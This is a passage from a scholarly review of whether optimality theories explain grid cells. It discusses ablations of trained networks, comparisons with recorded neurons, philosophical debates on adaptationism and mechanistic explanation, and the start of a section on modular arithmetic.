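| Sorscher and colleagues | Set the activity of the most grid-like units to zero | Least grid-like units | Much greater damage |
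| *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration* | Cut velocity inputs to subsets of units | Units' grid scores | Grid-like units contribute less |
| Redman and colleagues, one agent | Removed the units with the highest grid, band or border scores | Randomly chosen units | Greater damage in all three cases |

Setting a unit to zero removes it from both the integration and the readout. Sorscher's group did not adjust the output weights after the ablation, and measured error as the distance between the animal's true position and the centre of the most active place cell's field. If the output relied mainly on grid units, this error would grow even if the band cells still encoded the correct position.

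Cutting a unit's velocity input leaves its connections to the output intact, so this tests only whether velocity signals enter the network through that unit. A grid unit could seem unimportant in this test and still help integrate velocity signals that arrive through the band cells. The results of Sorscher's and Pettersen's groups are therefore compatible if velocity enters mainly through band cells and position is read out mainly from grid cells.

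That would not fully explain Schøyen's result, because a network that works without its grid units must read out position from the remaining ones. The choice of which units to remove may explain some of the difference. Redman and colleagues found that in single-agent networks the units with the highest band and border scores also had some grid structure. Removing the most grid-like units could therefore also remove part of the band signal.

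Removing the least grid-like units may also miss the band cells. On a large map, a pattern of stripes has a grid score near zero because it doesn't match itself after any of the rotations used in the score. A square lattice scores far below zero because it matches itself when rotated by 90 degrees. Schaeffer's group found square lattices alongside hexagonal ones in networks of this type, so band cells could fall in the middle of the ranking, and neither of Sorscher's ablations would remove them.

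The apparent damage from removing units also depends on how it is measured. The irregular units improved the reconstruction of the place-cell code, yet removing them barely changed the position error. That error depends only on which place cell is most active, so the rest of the output could get considerably worse without changing the error.

A better experiment would separate the grid units' two roles, integration and readout, by cutting only their connections to the output in one test and only their connections to other recurrent units in another. Measuring the error over time would also help tell the roles apart. A damaged readout should cause an error that appears immediately and stays about the same size, while a damaged integrator should cause one that accumulates as the animal moves.

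### Tracking two agents

Redman's group mainly studied how a network tracks two agents in the same room. The hand-designed circuit isn't suited to this, because a movement signal pushes every bump on the sheet in the same direction. The group gave its networks the speed and direction of both agents and trained them to produce the sum of the place-cell activities for the two positions.

These networks had lower grid scores than single-agent networks, and some of their most grid-like units had honeycomb-shaped maps. Border and band responses were stronger, and the activity didn't show clear signs of a torus. Removing the most grid-like, border-like or band-like units did less harm than in single-agent networks. Removing units that carried information about the agents' relative positions did more harm.

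Reduced capacity per agent does not fully explain the weaker grids, because single-agent networks of half the size did not develop the same responses. The group had also reduced the penalty on large recurrent weights to improve performance, but grid scores were lower even with the original penalty.

Without further training, the two-agent networks could track a single agent with an error below 10 centimetres. Single-agent networks had an error of about a metre when tested on two agents, and retraining improved them substantially only if their recurrent weights could change. So two networks can both path-integrate a single agent well but use different codes, depending on what else they have learned. If animals routinely keep track of one another, a derivation based on a single moving animal may have the wrong objective.

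### Present, but doing a different job

If the two-ring account is right, a trained network can contain the grid code that a theory predicts but use it for a different function. The grid code may be optimal for producing the required output with nonnegative activities, while band cells do most of the path integration. The normative explanation would correctly say why the output layer receives a hexagonal code, but would be wrong about how the network tracks position. Splitting these functions between cell types is easier when the network has many units, whereas the derivations favour grids only when neurons are scarce.

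This is hard to detect from the grid units' activity alone. Suppose the grid activity *g(x)* is only a copy assembled from the band cells. It still changes regularly as the animal moves, so researchers could find a rule *f* with *g(x + Δx) = f(g(x), Δx)* that predicts it perfectly. The rule would be a true description of the activity even if no connection between grid units carried it out and the network could keep tracking position without them.

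Researchers could test whether the grid units store the position by briefly replacing those units' activity with the pattern for a nearby place and leaving the other units alone. If the grid units store the position, the network's later estimates should stay displaced. If they copy it from the band cells, the estimates should return to the correct path as soon as the band cells drive the grid units again.

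## Comparisons with recorded neurons and experiments on animals

A network can path-integrate well and still work differently from a brain. Researchers can measure the resemblance by testing how well the network's units predict the activity of recorded neurons, but many different models can score highly on this test. Recordings and interventions that test a specific prediction about the circuit are more informative, and some have produced evidence against the normative theories.

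### Predicting neurons from model units

Most entorhinal neurons don't have a hexagonal map, so grid scores alone cannot show whether a model resembles the whole population. Neural regression compares all the cells. For each recorded neuron, researchers look for a weighted sum of the model's maps that reproduces the neuron's map:

*r(x) ≈ w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + w_N g_N(x)*

Researchers fit weights that predict a neuron's firing from the network's units at some positions, then correlate the predictions with the neuron's firing at the others. The network is already trained, so only these weights depend on neural data.

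Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, applied this method to 620 cells from 12 mice foraging in an open arena. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the positions and tested them on the rest. To find out what score would count as good, they also predicted each mouse's cells by combining the maps of other mice's cells, which gave a median correlation of 0.83. Even between mice, the correlation was only 0.52 when they matched each cell with the most similar cell in another mouse instead of combining maps.

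The best network, which had gated, rectified units and a place-cell target, explained the neurons' activity almost as well as neurons from other mice did. Untrained networks did worse, as did networks trained to output coordinates and a model consisting mainly of grid cells. The best network also did well on recordings from eight other mice running along a virtual track, especially when it was given the positions of the visual cues. Because the track recordings came from different cells, the group had to fit new weights. The result therefore shows that the network's maps were still useful for predicting neural activity, but not that particular units corresponded to particular neurons.

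Nayebi's group then removed all units with a grid score above 0.3, which made up 21 to 24 per cent of the layer, from its two best networks. Performance fell by a few per cent at most. This did slightly more harm than removing the same number of other units in one network, and slightly less in the other. The two networks predicted the neurons about equally well but differed in whether the units with high grid scores mattered more than the others, so we cannot infer from a high prediction score which cells an animal relies on.

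### What the score measures

Schaeffer and colleagues found the high scores puzzling, because networks of this kind have few grid cells, usually form only one module and learn from unrealistic place cells. They suggested that the scores might depend on how many independent patterns a network's maps contain. A common measure of this is the participation ratio,

*PR = (Σ λᵣ)² / Σ λᵣ²*

where λᵣ is the variance of the activity along its *r*-th principal component. If all the variance lies along one component, the ratio is 1. If ten components share it equally, the ratio is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2.

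A weighted sum of a model's units can only produce maps that those units span. Suppose smooth maps of a room can vary in 40 independent and equally important ways. With enough data to fit the weights, a model that covers 10 of them at random will capture about a quarter of the variance in a typical map, and one that covers 30 will capture about three quarters, even if no unit resembles a neuron. A perfect grid module covers only six dimensions (plus a constant), however many cells it has, because all its maps consist of the same three waves. A model made only of such grid cells is therefore at a disadvantage in this comparison, whether or not mice use grid cells to path-integrate.

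Schaeffer's group trained the same architectures and found that those with higher participation ratios had higher published scores. They later pointed out that two other groups had found the same relationship, one in the visual cortex of macaques and the other in human hearing. They also cite a test in which regression was poor at identifying the correct network, even though it was among the candidates.

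The correlation does not prove that dimensionality causes the high scores, and the group called its evidence preliminary. Training might increase both a network's dimensionality and its resemblance to the brain. High dimensionality may also be a real feature of entorhinal cortex that a good model should share, but many different mechanisms could have that feature.

Sorscher and colleagues used their trained network to predict the maps of 778 neurons recorded in foraging rats. It did nearly as well as neurons from other rats, while perfect hexagonal grids of several sizes did clearly worse. As a control, they generated random maps with the same mean and covariance as the recorded ones but no other structure. These random maps do not path-integrate or compute anything else, yet they predicted the recorded maps essentially as well as other rats' neurons did.

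Sorscher's group concluded that the irregular cells probably contain little structure beyond their mean and covariance, at least that this test can detect. But the test misses known structure in grid cells, because the covariance determines which frequencies are strong in the ring of equally good waves but not how each cell combines them. Populations of hexagonal, square and shapeless maps can therefore have the same covariance, and a weighted sum of shapeless maps can produce a hexagonal one.

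Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, gives exactly the same score when the activity patterns are rotated, because rotating the weights with them changes neither the prediction nor the penalty. Nayebi's group found that something close to ridge regression suited most cells best. The group's scores therefore cannot distinguish grid cells from their mixtures, the difference that the constraint of nonnegative firing rates was supposed to explain. Penalties that force most weights to zero make individual units matter more, but the random maps also did well under such a penalty in Sorscher's comparison.

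### The torus in waking and sleeping rats

The continuous attractor model predicts, more specifically, that the joint activity of one module lies on a torus and that each cell keeps its place on that torus even when the animal is asleep. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats, identified six modules, and analysed from each between 65 and 149 grid cells without strong head-direction tuning.

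Their method treats the population's activity at each moment as a point. It puts a ball around every point, enlarges all the balls together, and records which holes last over a wide range of sizes. A torus is one connected piece with two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. In the open arena, all six modules had these features, which lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

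The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One of the two modules that lacked it in slow-wave sleep showed it when the group analysed only the cells that fire in bursts. The other had only 72 usable cells. The relations between place cells change during sleep. If input from place cells imposed the grid pattern, the relations between grid cells should change too. Their stability suggests that connections within the grid system maintain them.

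*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in the grid cell activity of head-fixed mice running on a wheel, so the torus doesn't require two-dimensional movement either. But the torus doesn't reveal the whole circuit, because two ring attractors supplying a population of grid cells would also produce one, as described earlier for trained networks. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) also found that rhythmic firing is key to making the torus appear, so the grid cells' spatial maps are only part of the explanation.

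### Shifted connections, and a possible second job

In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) looked for the attractor model's shifted connections from conjunctive cells to grid cells. They searched 1.4 million pairs of neurons from 16 rats for cases where one neuron consistently fired a few milliseconds before the other. Among 49,091 pairs of a conjunctive cell and an ordinary grid cell, they found 188 likely connections from the conjunctive cell to the grid cell.

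In 85 connected pairs of cells from 12 rats, the receiving cell's lattice was shifted from the conjunctive cell's by about a quarter of the grid spacing. The direction of the shift differed from the conjunctive cell's preferred direction by only 0.4 degrees on average, but individual pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 degrees. The circuit therefore seems to push activity in the right direction on average. Sorscher's trained network similarly did so only when its units were taken together. Spike timing is indirect evidence of a connection, since a third cell could drive both members of a pair with slightly different delays.

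Vollan's group, however, proposes that this circuit does more than track the animal. About eight times a second, the position encoded by the grid cells swept an average of 22 centimetres outwards from the rat's location. Successive sweeps usually alternated between left and right of the head's direction, at an angle of about 24 degrees, and on narrow tracks they extended over places the rat could not reach. A simulated agent that chose each sweep to overlap as little as possible with earlier ones also alternated, at about 33 degrees to either side.

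This explanation is also normative, and its objective is to cover the surroundings. If it is right, the grid code has to estimate the current location accurately and also support rapid excursions to nearby ones. The earlier derivations leave out the second requirement, and adding it could change which code is best.

### Disrupting grid cells in mice

Neither the torus nor the connections show that an animal needs its grid cells to find its way. Damage to the whole medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, but it also destroys many other kinds of cells. In *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017) tried to disrupt grid cells more selectively by removing NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor, from the retro-hippocampal region. This disrupted grid firing and impaired path integration, while other spatially selective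 cells in the medial entorhinal cortex kept their activity. They concluded that the disrupted grid firing accounted for the impairment.

Later authors disagree about how selective the manipulation was. Dorrell and Whittington call it the most precise evidence of its kind. Sorscher's group cites the same experiment to show how hard it is to separate grid cells from the rest of the entorhinal cortex. *Spatial memory deficits in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2023 review, describes a loss of grid regularity and also of spatial selectivity among the region's principal cells.

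Part of the disagreement may be about what "selective" means. The mice lost NMDA receptors throughout a region, not just in grid cells, so the experiment was selective only in which firing patterns changed. These receptors also help connections between neurons strengthen with experience, so losing them could affect learning without changing the other cells' maps. The experiment is good evidence that path integration requires something closely tied to regular grid firing, but it cannot show that the mouse needs the hexagonal pattern itself.

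Mice bred as a genetic model of early Alzheimer's disease have disrupted grid cells. In *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* (2022), mice had to find food in complete darkness and return straight to a refuge. Adult mice with the disease genes first touched the wall at the refuge 29 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for healthy adults. But the behavioural tests and the recordings used different mice, so the study cannot show whether the animals with the worst grids also made the largest errors, and the disease could affect navigation in other ways.

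NYSCF's *Uncovering the Secrets Of Our Internal GPS* reports that deleting the gene HCN1 in the medial entorhinal cortex of mice increased grid spacing without affecting surrounding cells. The place fields in the hippocampus also grew, and the mice navigated less well. This links the scale of the grid code to that of the place code, but the larger place fields might have caused part of the impairment.

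Natural variation in behaviour provides evidence without damaging the brain. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, recorded grid cells in mice during a location memory task. Sometimes the cells fired at fixed places on the track, and at other times they encoded distance travelled independently of the track. When the task required path integration, the mice performed better while the cells fired at fixed places. This fits the view that mice use the grid code, although a third factor such as attention could both anchor the firing to the track and improve performance.

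### Darkness, walls, rewards and three dimensions

A path integrator should keep working in the dark. Hafting and colleagues found that grids in rats kept their spacing in darkness, but *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing* (Chen, Manson and colleagues, 2016) found that darkness significantly disrupted grids in mice, even though head-direction cells still provided largely normal information. Drift is one possible explanation. If errors accumulate quickly without vision, a cell fires at a different place on each visit, so its average map blurs even though it is still adding up movements.

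Average maps can also mislead if the cells change their reference frame, the landmarks relative to which they encode position. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) reports such changes in mice, although the grid cells still tracked movement accurately. According to Carboncopies' *Dynamic Reference Frames in the Brain's Internal Map*, a summary of the work, the recordings included 931 grid cells, which could switch frames mid-trial. A map averaged over the whole trial would combine lattices anchored to different landmarks, and could look disordered even if the activity were regular within each frame. A disordered map is therefore weaker evidence against path integration than it first appears.

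Walls, corners, landmarks and rewards distort the lattice itself. The matrix derivations don't allow this, because they require the same step to change the activity in the same way everywhere. In Gardner's recordings on a wheel-shaped track, the cells' maps were no longer strictly periodic, but the torus remained and each cell kept roughly its usual position on it. In five of the six modules, position on the torus also predicted a cell's firing better than position in the room did. The relations within a module thus seem more rigid than its map of the room, which suggests that the distortion arises in how space maps onto the torus. The derivations can still explain those relations, but they need an additional account of this mapping.

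Some of the changes near rewards may result from the way animals move. In data from seven rats, Nayebi's network predicted firing with and without a reward separately, but did poorly when it had to predict both together. Giving the same network more realistic movements towards the reward improved the prediction considerably. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the same regression method and so has the same weaknesses.

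Three-dimensional space is harder for the theories to explain, because they predict lattices there and the recorded fields are irregular. This irregularity threatens their explanation of modules as well as hexagons. The main reason for having a module of shifted copies was that the current cell and the next step determine which cell should fire next. They no longer do if one cell's fields have different neighbours in different places.

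One possible defence is that the cells' joint activity remains toroidal in three dimensions, but space maps onto the torus irregularly, as may happen to a lesser degree near walls. Researchers could test this by checking whether pairs of cells keep the same firing relationships when an animal moves from a flat floor into a three-dimensional space. Another possible defence is that these animals don't path-integrate accurately in all three dimensions. That would change the objective to fit the result, so it would need independent behavioural evidence.

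### Modules from smooth gradients

Normative theories explain why several modules might be useful, but not how a developing brain produces them. In a 2025 *Nature* article, Khona, Chandra and Fiete proposed that discrete modules arise from smooth gradients in the tissue combined with local interactions between neurons. This process does not require any measure of how well the animal encodes its position.

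A simplified example shows how a smooth gradient can produce sharp boundaries. Suppose local interactions allow stable patterns with two, three or four bumps of activity per unit length of tissue, and a cellular property changes gradually along the cortex so that the target number of bumps rises smoothly from 2 to 4. Each stretch of tissue settles on the stable pattern closest to its target. This gives three modules, with two bumps until the target passes 2.5, three until it passes 3.5, and then four. If a step by the animal moves the activity the same distance across the tissue in every module, neighbouring grid spacings differ by factors of 1.5 and 1.33. These factors lie on either side of the measured average of 1.42, but that is not evidence for the account, because they follow from the numbers chosen for the example.

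Dorrell and Whittington group this work with the mechanistic models. It explains how the modules form, while the optimality account explains why, so both can be true. Evolution could have kept gradients of this kind because the modules they produce make a good code. The developmental account would then explain how the animal reaches the modular solution, which the derivations do not.

The two accounts do conflict over what the existence of modules is evidence for. If most tissues with such gradients break up into modules anyway, finding modules in a rat is weak evidence that natural selection favoured them for coding. The case for optimality would then have to rest on details that development alone doesn't determine. The small angles between neighbouring modules would be one such detail, unless the developmental account predicts them too.

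The ratio between spacings would not help, since development could set it anywhere between about 1.4 and 2 while hardly making the code worse. A more useful experiment would alter the gradient and measure the modules and how well the animal navigates. If the number of modules changed with the gradient even when navigation became worse, development would explain the number of modules in that animal, although past selection might still explain why the normal gradient exists.

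## Philosophical arguments about what an optimality result explains

The claim that a rat has several grid modules because selection favoured them is an answer to a "why" question. Biologists and philosophers have long argued about how much evidence such an answer needs and whether we can learn anything from it about how the system works. Most of their examples come from animal behaviour and vision, but the arguments also apply to grid cells.

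### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

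One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which adds prices at the computational level. Buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in separate piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr observed that these requirements define addition, which explains why the register adds. But they do not determine whether it uses decimal or binary digits, or whether it is made of gears or transistors.

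Path integration has a simple description at Marr's computational level, where the new position is the old one plus the movement. Coordinates, place cells and grid cells can all satisfy this description. Marr thought his levels were only loosely related, which leaves open how far the computational description constrains the representation and algorithm, or their physical implementation.

Normative theories of grid cells are meant to show that the task tightly constrains the representation, by deriving the representation from the task. The derivations work only with further assumptions about the hardware, such as nonnegative firing rates and a limited number of neurons. The grid code therefore follows, at best, from the computational level together with part of the implementation level. An artificial network with different hardware limits could have a different best code for the same task.

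### By-products and untested stories

The best-known criticism of optimality reasoning in biology is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Putting a dome on rounded arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces for them. A biological trait can also be a by-product that the animal has found a use for. Tyrannosaurs probably used their tiny front legs for something, but the legs may have shrunk because their growth was linked to that of the head and hind legs.

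The hexagonal pattern could be a by-product in this sense. If grid cells combine the stripes of two sets of band cells, their maps are hexagonal whether or not hexagons are useful. The distinction between current use and origin also limits what we can learn from disrupting grid cells in mice. If navigation suffers, it depends on something the manipulation damaged, but selection may have favoured that thing for another reason.

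Gould and Lewontin also objected that biologists accepted adaptive explanations merely because they were plausible. David Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests three times, ten days apart, while the resident male was away. The returning male was most aggressive the first time, before his mate had laid eggs. Barash reasoned that a rival is a greater threat before laying. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male may just have recognised the dummy on later visits, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after laying. When a second group found no such behaviour in a related species, it kept the adaptive explanation by proposing that replacement mates were scarcer in that species.

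Theorists of grid cells have also moved from one objective to another, but the comparison is only partly fair, because anyone can optimise a proposed objective numerically and find that it gives the wrong code. This happened when similarity matching produced place cells. The criticism about missing alternatives does apply. The first training experiments needed a control much like the one Barash left out, in this case a network that learns the same output without integrating any movement. Such networks were later found to develop hexagonal patterns too.

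A further problem is deciding what counts as a trait. Gould and Lewontin's example is the human chin, which results from the interaction of two growth fields and may not need its own explanation. Derivations of the grid code treat grid cells as a separate trait and leave out conjunctive cells, although the two types probably work as one circuit.

### What a test of optimality requires

In 1990 the biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models as a way to test our understanding of the constraints on evolution, not to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions. On this view the models assume optimality, so when one fails, we learn that its objective or constraints were wrong. This approach has helped research on grid cells, where pure coding objectives failed to align the lattices and so drew attention to path integration. But if a model fits only after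 its objective or constraints are revised, the fit is not evidence of optimality, because optimality was assumed throughout.

Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that selection is the dominant cause of most traits, that explaining apparent design is biology's central question, and that looking for good design is the best way to study organisms. Someone can follow the third as a research method without believing the first.

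Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, argued that the optimality of a trait is something to establish by testing. They distinguished three claims of increasing strength:

- Selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- Selection was an important cause of it.
- Selection alone is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal.

Selection can be important without being sufficient to reach the optimum. For example, if the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version, so the population can never consist only of the fittest type.

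Orzack and Sober test the strongest claim by starting with a model in which selection is the only cause. If its predictions fit the data, and adding other causes such as chance or genetic constraints would not significantly improve them, selection is a sufficient explanation. The predictions must match the measured values within sampling error, because a correct trend shows only that selection acted in the predicted direction. The model must also fit all individuals equally well, since a population can match the optimum on average while its members differ for reasons unrelated to selection.

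Two studies of wasps show different outcomes of the test. Female digger wasps either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, a model accurately predicted how often they did each, and individual females did not differ significantly, so Orzack and Sober accept that the behaviour is optimal there. The same model failed in Michigan. For the sex ratios of a parasitic wasp, models predicted the right trend in most of 12 strains, but the predicted values were wrong and the strains differed from one another. Selection was therefore important but not sufficient to explain the ratios. Orzack and Sober found no study among hundreds of others that could distinguish between these two conclusions.

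We can also apply Orzack and Sober's standard to the spacing ratio between grid-cell modules. Wei's group predicted a ratio for idealised neurons that differs from the measured one, and a range for realistic neurons that is too wide for a strict numerical test. The measured ratio is also an average over animals, which by this standard can support at most the claim that selection was important. To support a stronger claim, researchers would need precise measurements of several modules in each of many rats.

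Selection may have influenced the choice of ratio even though the number of cells required hardly changes between the idealised and the measured ratio. Orzack and Sober use a standard rule from population genetics by which selection is negligible when 2*Ns* is far below 1, where *N* is the effective population size and *s* is the loss of fitness. In a population of 10,000, a loss of 0.005 per cent gives 2*Ns* = 1. A loss of fitness much too small to measure could therefore have affected evolution, but nobody knows whether having 6 per cent more grid cells reduces fitness even that much.

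The small angles between modules are more promising, because the theory predicts a narrow range and measurements reportedly match it. Applying the test would also mean checking whether each animal shows these angles and whether a model of development predicts them better. In three dimensions, by contrast, the strongest claim fails for now because the recordings don't match the theory. A theorist could revise the constraints, but Orzack and Sober accept this only if the revision has independent support and the individuals then fit the revised theory equally well.

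Current evidence therefore supports at most the middle claim, that selection for an accurate, easily updated code was an important cause of modules with shifted lattices. Many modellers may intend no more than that. Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom use optimality models to claim that selection was the only important influence, and that more often they claim only that the model correctly represents selection's role.

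### Can efficiency explain without a mechanism?

Philosophers disagree about whether the optimality of a neural code explains anything about the brain. Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that a model explains only if it maps onto a mechanism. Its variables must correspond to parts or activities of the system, and the relations between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) sets out the distinction behind this view: a model without such a mapping is merely phenomenal, even if it describes and predicts very well. By this standard, a formula that gives a grid cell's firing rate at every position explains nothing.

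Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that explanations based on efficient coding are an exception. One of her examples is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input drive *E* divided by the total drive of the local population plus a constant:

*response = E / (c + ΣE)*

Let *c* be 10, and suppose a vertical bar gives one visual neuron a drive of 10 and its neighbours none. The response is 10/20, or 0.5. If we add a horizontal bar that drives the neighbours by 20 in total but not the neuron itself, the response falls to 10/40, or 0.25. Researchers have found this kind of suppression in systems as different as insect smell and primate vision, although the biophysical processes behind it vary. One explanation for this shared computation is that neurons transmit information with less redundancy when the activity around them scales down their own. We can also use this explanation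 to work out what would change under other conditions, such as less redundant stimuli, without describing a circuit.

In reply, Wajnerman Paz (2017) accepts some pluralism but argues that such explanations are at least partly mechanistic. He adds that any neurocognitive phenomenon with an explanation also has a purely mechanistic one.

Grid cells give some support to both sides. According to the derivations, the best code would consist of place cells if neurons were plentiful, and of scattered fields if the animal never had to update its position. We could not read this directly off a wiring diagram. But saying that a brain has a code *because* the code is efficient makes a causal claim about evolution or learning. Chirimuuta's argument lets us leave out the details of the circuit, but we still need evidence about how the code arose. The argument also doesn't justify claims about which cells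 carry out the computation. The explanation of normalisation is general because many mechanisms can carry it out, so we cannot use it to identify the one a particular brain uses.

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) loosens Craver and Kaplan's requirement so that a model can match the brain at a more abstract level, without a counterpart for every part. This is reasonable, since no useful model includes everything, but whether a model matches can then depend on the level chosen. A rat's grid module matches both the single-sheet model and the two-ring model if we ask only about the torus, but it doesn't match both if we ask which cells first integrate velocity.

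### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

*Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) proposes a more experimental approach. Researchers train networks on a task that people perform and test when the networks develop properties found in the brain. If a property appears in networks trained on that task but not in networks trained on others, the task is a candidate explanation for it. Kanwisher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the similarity between vision models and brains "so did not have to be". Schaeffer's group made this kind of comparison for grid cells, and the results pointed to the place-cell target, rather than path integration, as the explanation.

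Cao and Yamins offer a reason to expect such similarities. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so any two systems that solve it are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle.

A count of codes for the corridor shows how this could work. If we join the ends of the twelve-spot corridor and use seven on-off cells, there are about 10²⁵ codes that give each spot its own pattern. If we also require every step to the right to update the code in the same way, with each cell passing its activity to one fixed successor, 30,240 codes remain, or six if we ignore how the cells are numbered. Each of the six has a module of three cells and a module of four. If we also ask for as few active cells as possible, only the code with one active cell in each module remains.

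The result depends, however, on the number of cells. With twelve cells instead of seven, a place code also meets the requirements and needs only one active cell, so it becomes the best code. Many more codes are also good enough. Cao and Yamins's principle therefore applies to a network of fixed size, and a task that is hard for a small network may be easy for a large one. The networks in the sweep by Schaeffer's group were probably large in this sense, so the principle would lead us to expect many different solutions, and the networks did differ.

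In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the informal principle into theorems. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units a layer needs to reach a given loss (the quantity that training minimises). If two adjacent layers of one network match those of another up to a linear map, the units used for the task in the earlier layer must match one to one. If a task requires 60 of a layer's 1,000 units, its difficulty therefore guarantees a match for only 6 per cent of the layer's units. The guarantee is strong for minimal networks but weaker for the networks researchers usually train, which have more units than the task requires.

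Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable" for sufficiently hard tasks. They argue that high dimensionality alone does not explain the observed similarity, because successive layers of vision models match successive areas of the brain. However, in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos, and found that very different models matched many regions equally well. Even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce how each region's activity relates to that of the others, although this pattern was stable from person to person. Good predictions may be enough to make a model a useful tool, but they are weak evidence that it computes the way the brain does.

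### Evolution compared with gradient training

Biologists rarely know the objective behind a trait. *Optimality Explanations* points out that their models usually replace fitness with something easier to measure, such as average energy intake. Biologists also can't rerun the evolution of the rat. People who train a network know its loss exactly, can save the weights at every stage, and can start again with a different loss or random seed. Knowing the loss removes one weakness of the biological argument, because nobody has to guess the training objective.

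Training networks also makes Orzack and Sober's test practical, with networks trained from different seeds in place of individual animals and the loss in place of selection. If the loss sufficiently explains a code, every seed should produce that code, and knowing the learning rate or the initial weights should not help us predict it. Grid-like units have generally not met this standard, since they depended on the seed and on training details such as dropout.

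A loss does not fully determine which solution training reaches. Suppose a model has to make two weights add up to 1, with the loss (*w₁* + *w₂* − 1)². Every pair with the right sum is equally good. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so it goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), but from (1, −1) to (1.5, −0.5). The loss explains why the sum is 1, and the starting point explains how that sum is split between the weights. With a small penalty on large weights, both runs would end near (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty would explain the even split. In a real network, many sources of inductive bias together determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

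By-products can survive training for a similar reason. If changing a unit's activity would not change the loss, the gradient will not remove that activity. Evolution works less directly, since selection acts on whole animals and changes the genes that guide development and learning, not each connection. A useless feature may therefore come from how a brain develops, or from a network's initial weights or architecture.

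The loss may also differ from the task an interpreter has in mind. In the grid-cell experiments, the loss compares the network's output with a list of target activities. "Path integration" describes what the network must do to get a low loss, but so does "reproducing a centre-surround place code", and the second description better predicted where hexagons appeared. We cannot tell which description matters from the formula for the loss, so researchers have to change the training so that the two descriptions predict different results.

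Recent philosophical work on interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, is closer to Craver and Kaplan's view than to Chirimuuta's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as a search for falsifiable explanations of the model itself, which describe real structures inside it and trace how causes produce its behaviour. A derivation from the loss can be falsifiable, but it applies to every network trained on that loss, so on its own it does not identify a mechanism in any of them. The paper also identifies a conjecture underlying the field, that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. The best code under simple constraints is often easy to describe, so optimality results offer some support for this conjecture, but only where the network uses that code.

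*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) addresses the step from Marr's algorithmic level to the implementation. In causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network. For the corridor code, the algorithm has two counters, one running from 0 to 2 and the other from 0 to 3, and each step adds one to both. At spot 7 the counters stand at 1 and 3. Switching the three-cell module from cell 1 to cell 2 produces the pattern for spot 11. A network that implements the algorithm should then report spot 11 and, after a step to the right, spot 0. If it reports spot 8 after the step instead, it is storing the position somewhere else.

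## Modular arithmetic: derived solutions and reverse-engineered networks

Modular addition allows a much closer comparison of theory and mechanism than grid cells do, because theorists have derived the best solution for one kind of small network and other researchers have reverse-engineered trained networks to see what they compute. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. With *p* = 12, 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock face.

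### Addition as a shift on a ring

The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 form a ring, and adding *b* moves every number *b* places around it. If *a* is a position and *b* a movement, computing *a* + *b* is one step of path integration. But the network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about which numbers are neighbours, so it has to learn the ring structure.

As in the derivations with a matrix for each movement, waves turn shifts into rotations. We can place *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *k* is a whole-number frequency, and adding *b* then turns it by a further 2π*kb*/*p*. To answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score and picks the highest. A suitable score is

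*score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)*

which is greatest when *c* is the correct sum. Take *p* = 7 and the sum 3 + 6, which gives 2. There are only three different frequencies, because *k* = 4, 5 and 6 repeat the cosines of 3, 2 and 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies gives:

| Frequencies | Correct answer | One place off | Two places off | Three places off | Lead over best wrong answer, per frequency |
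|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
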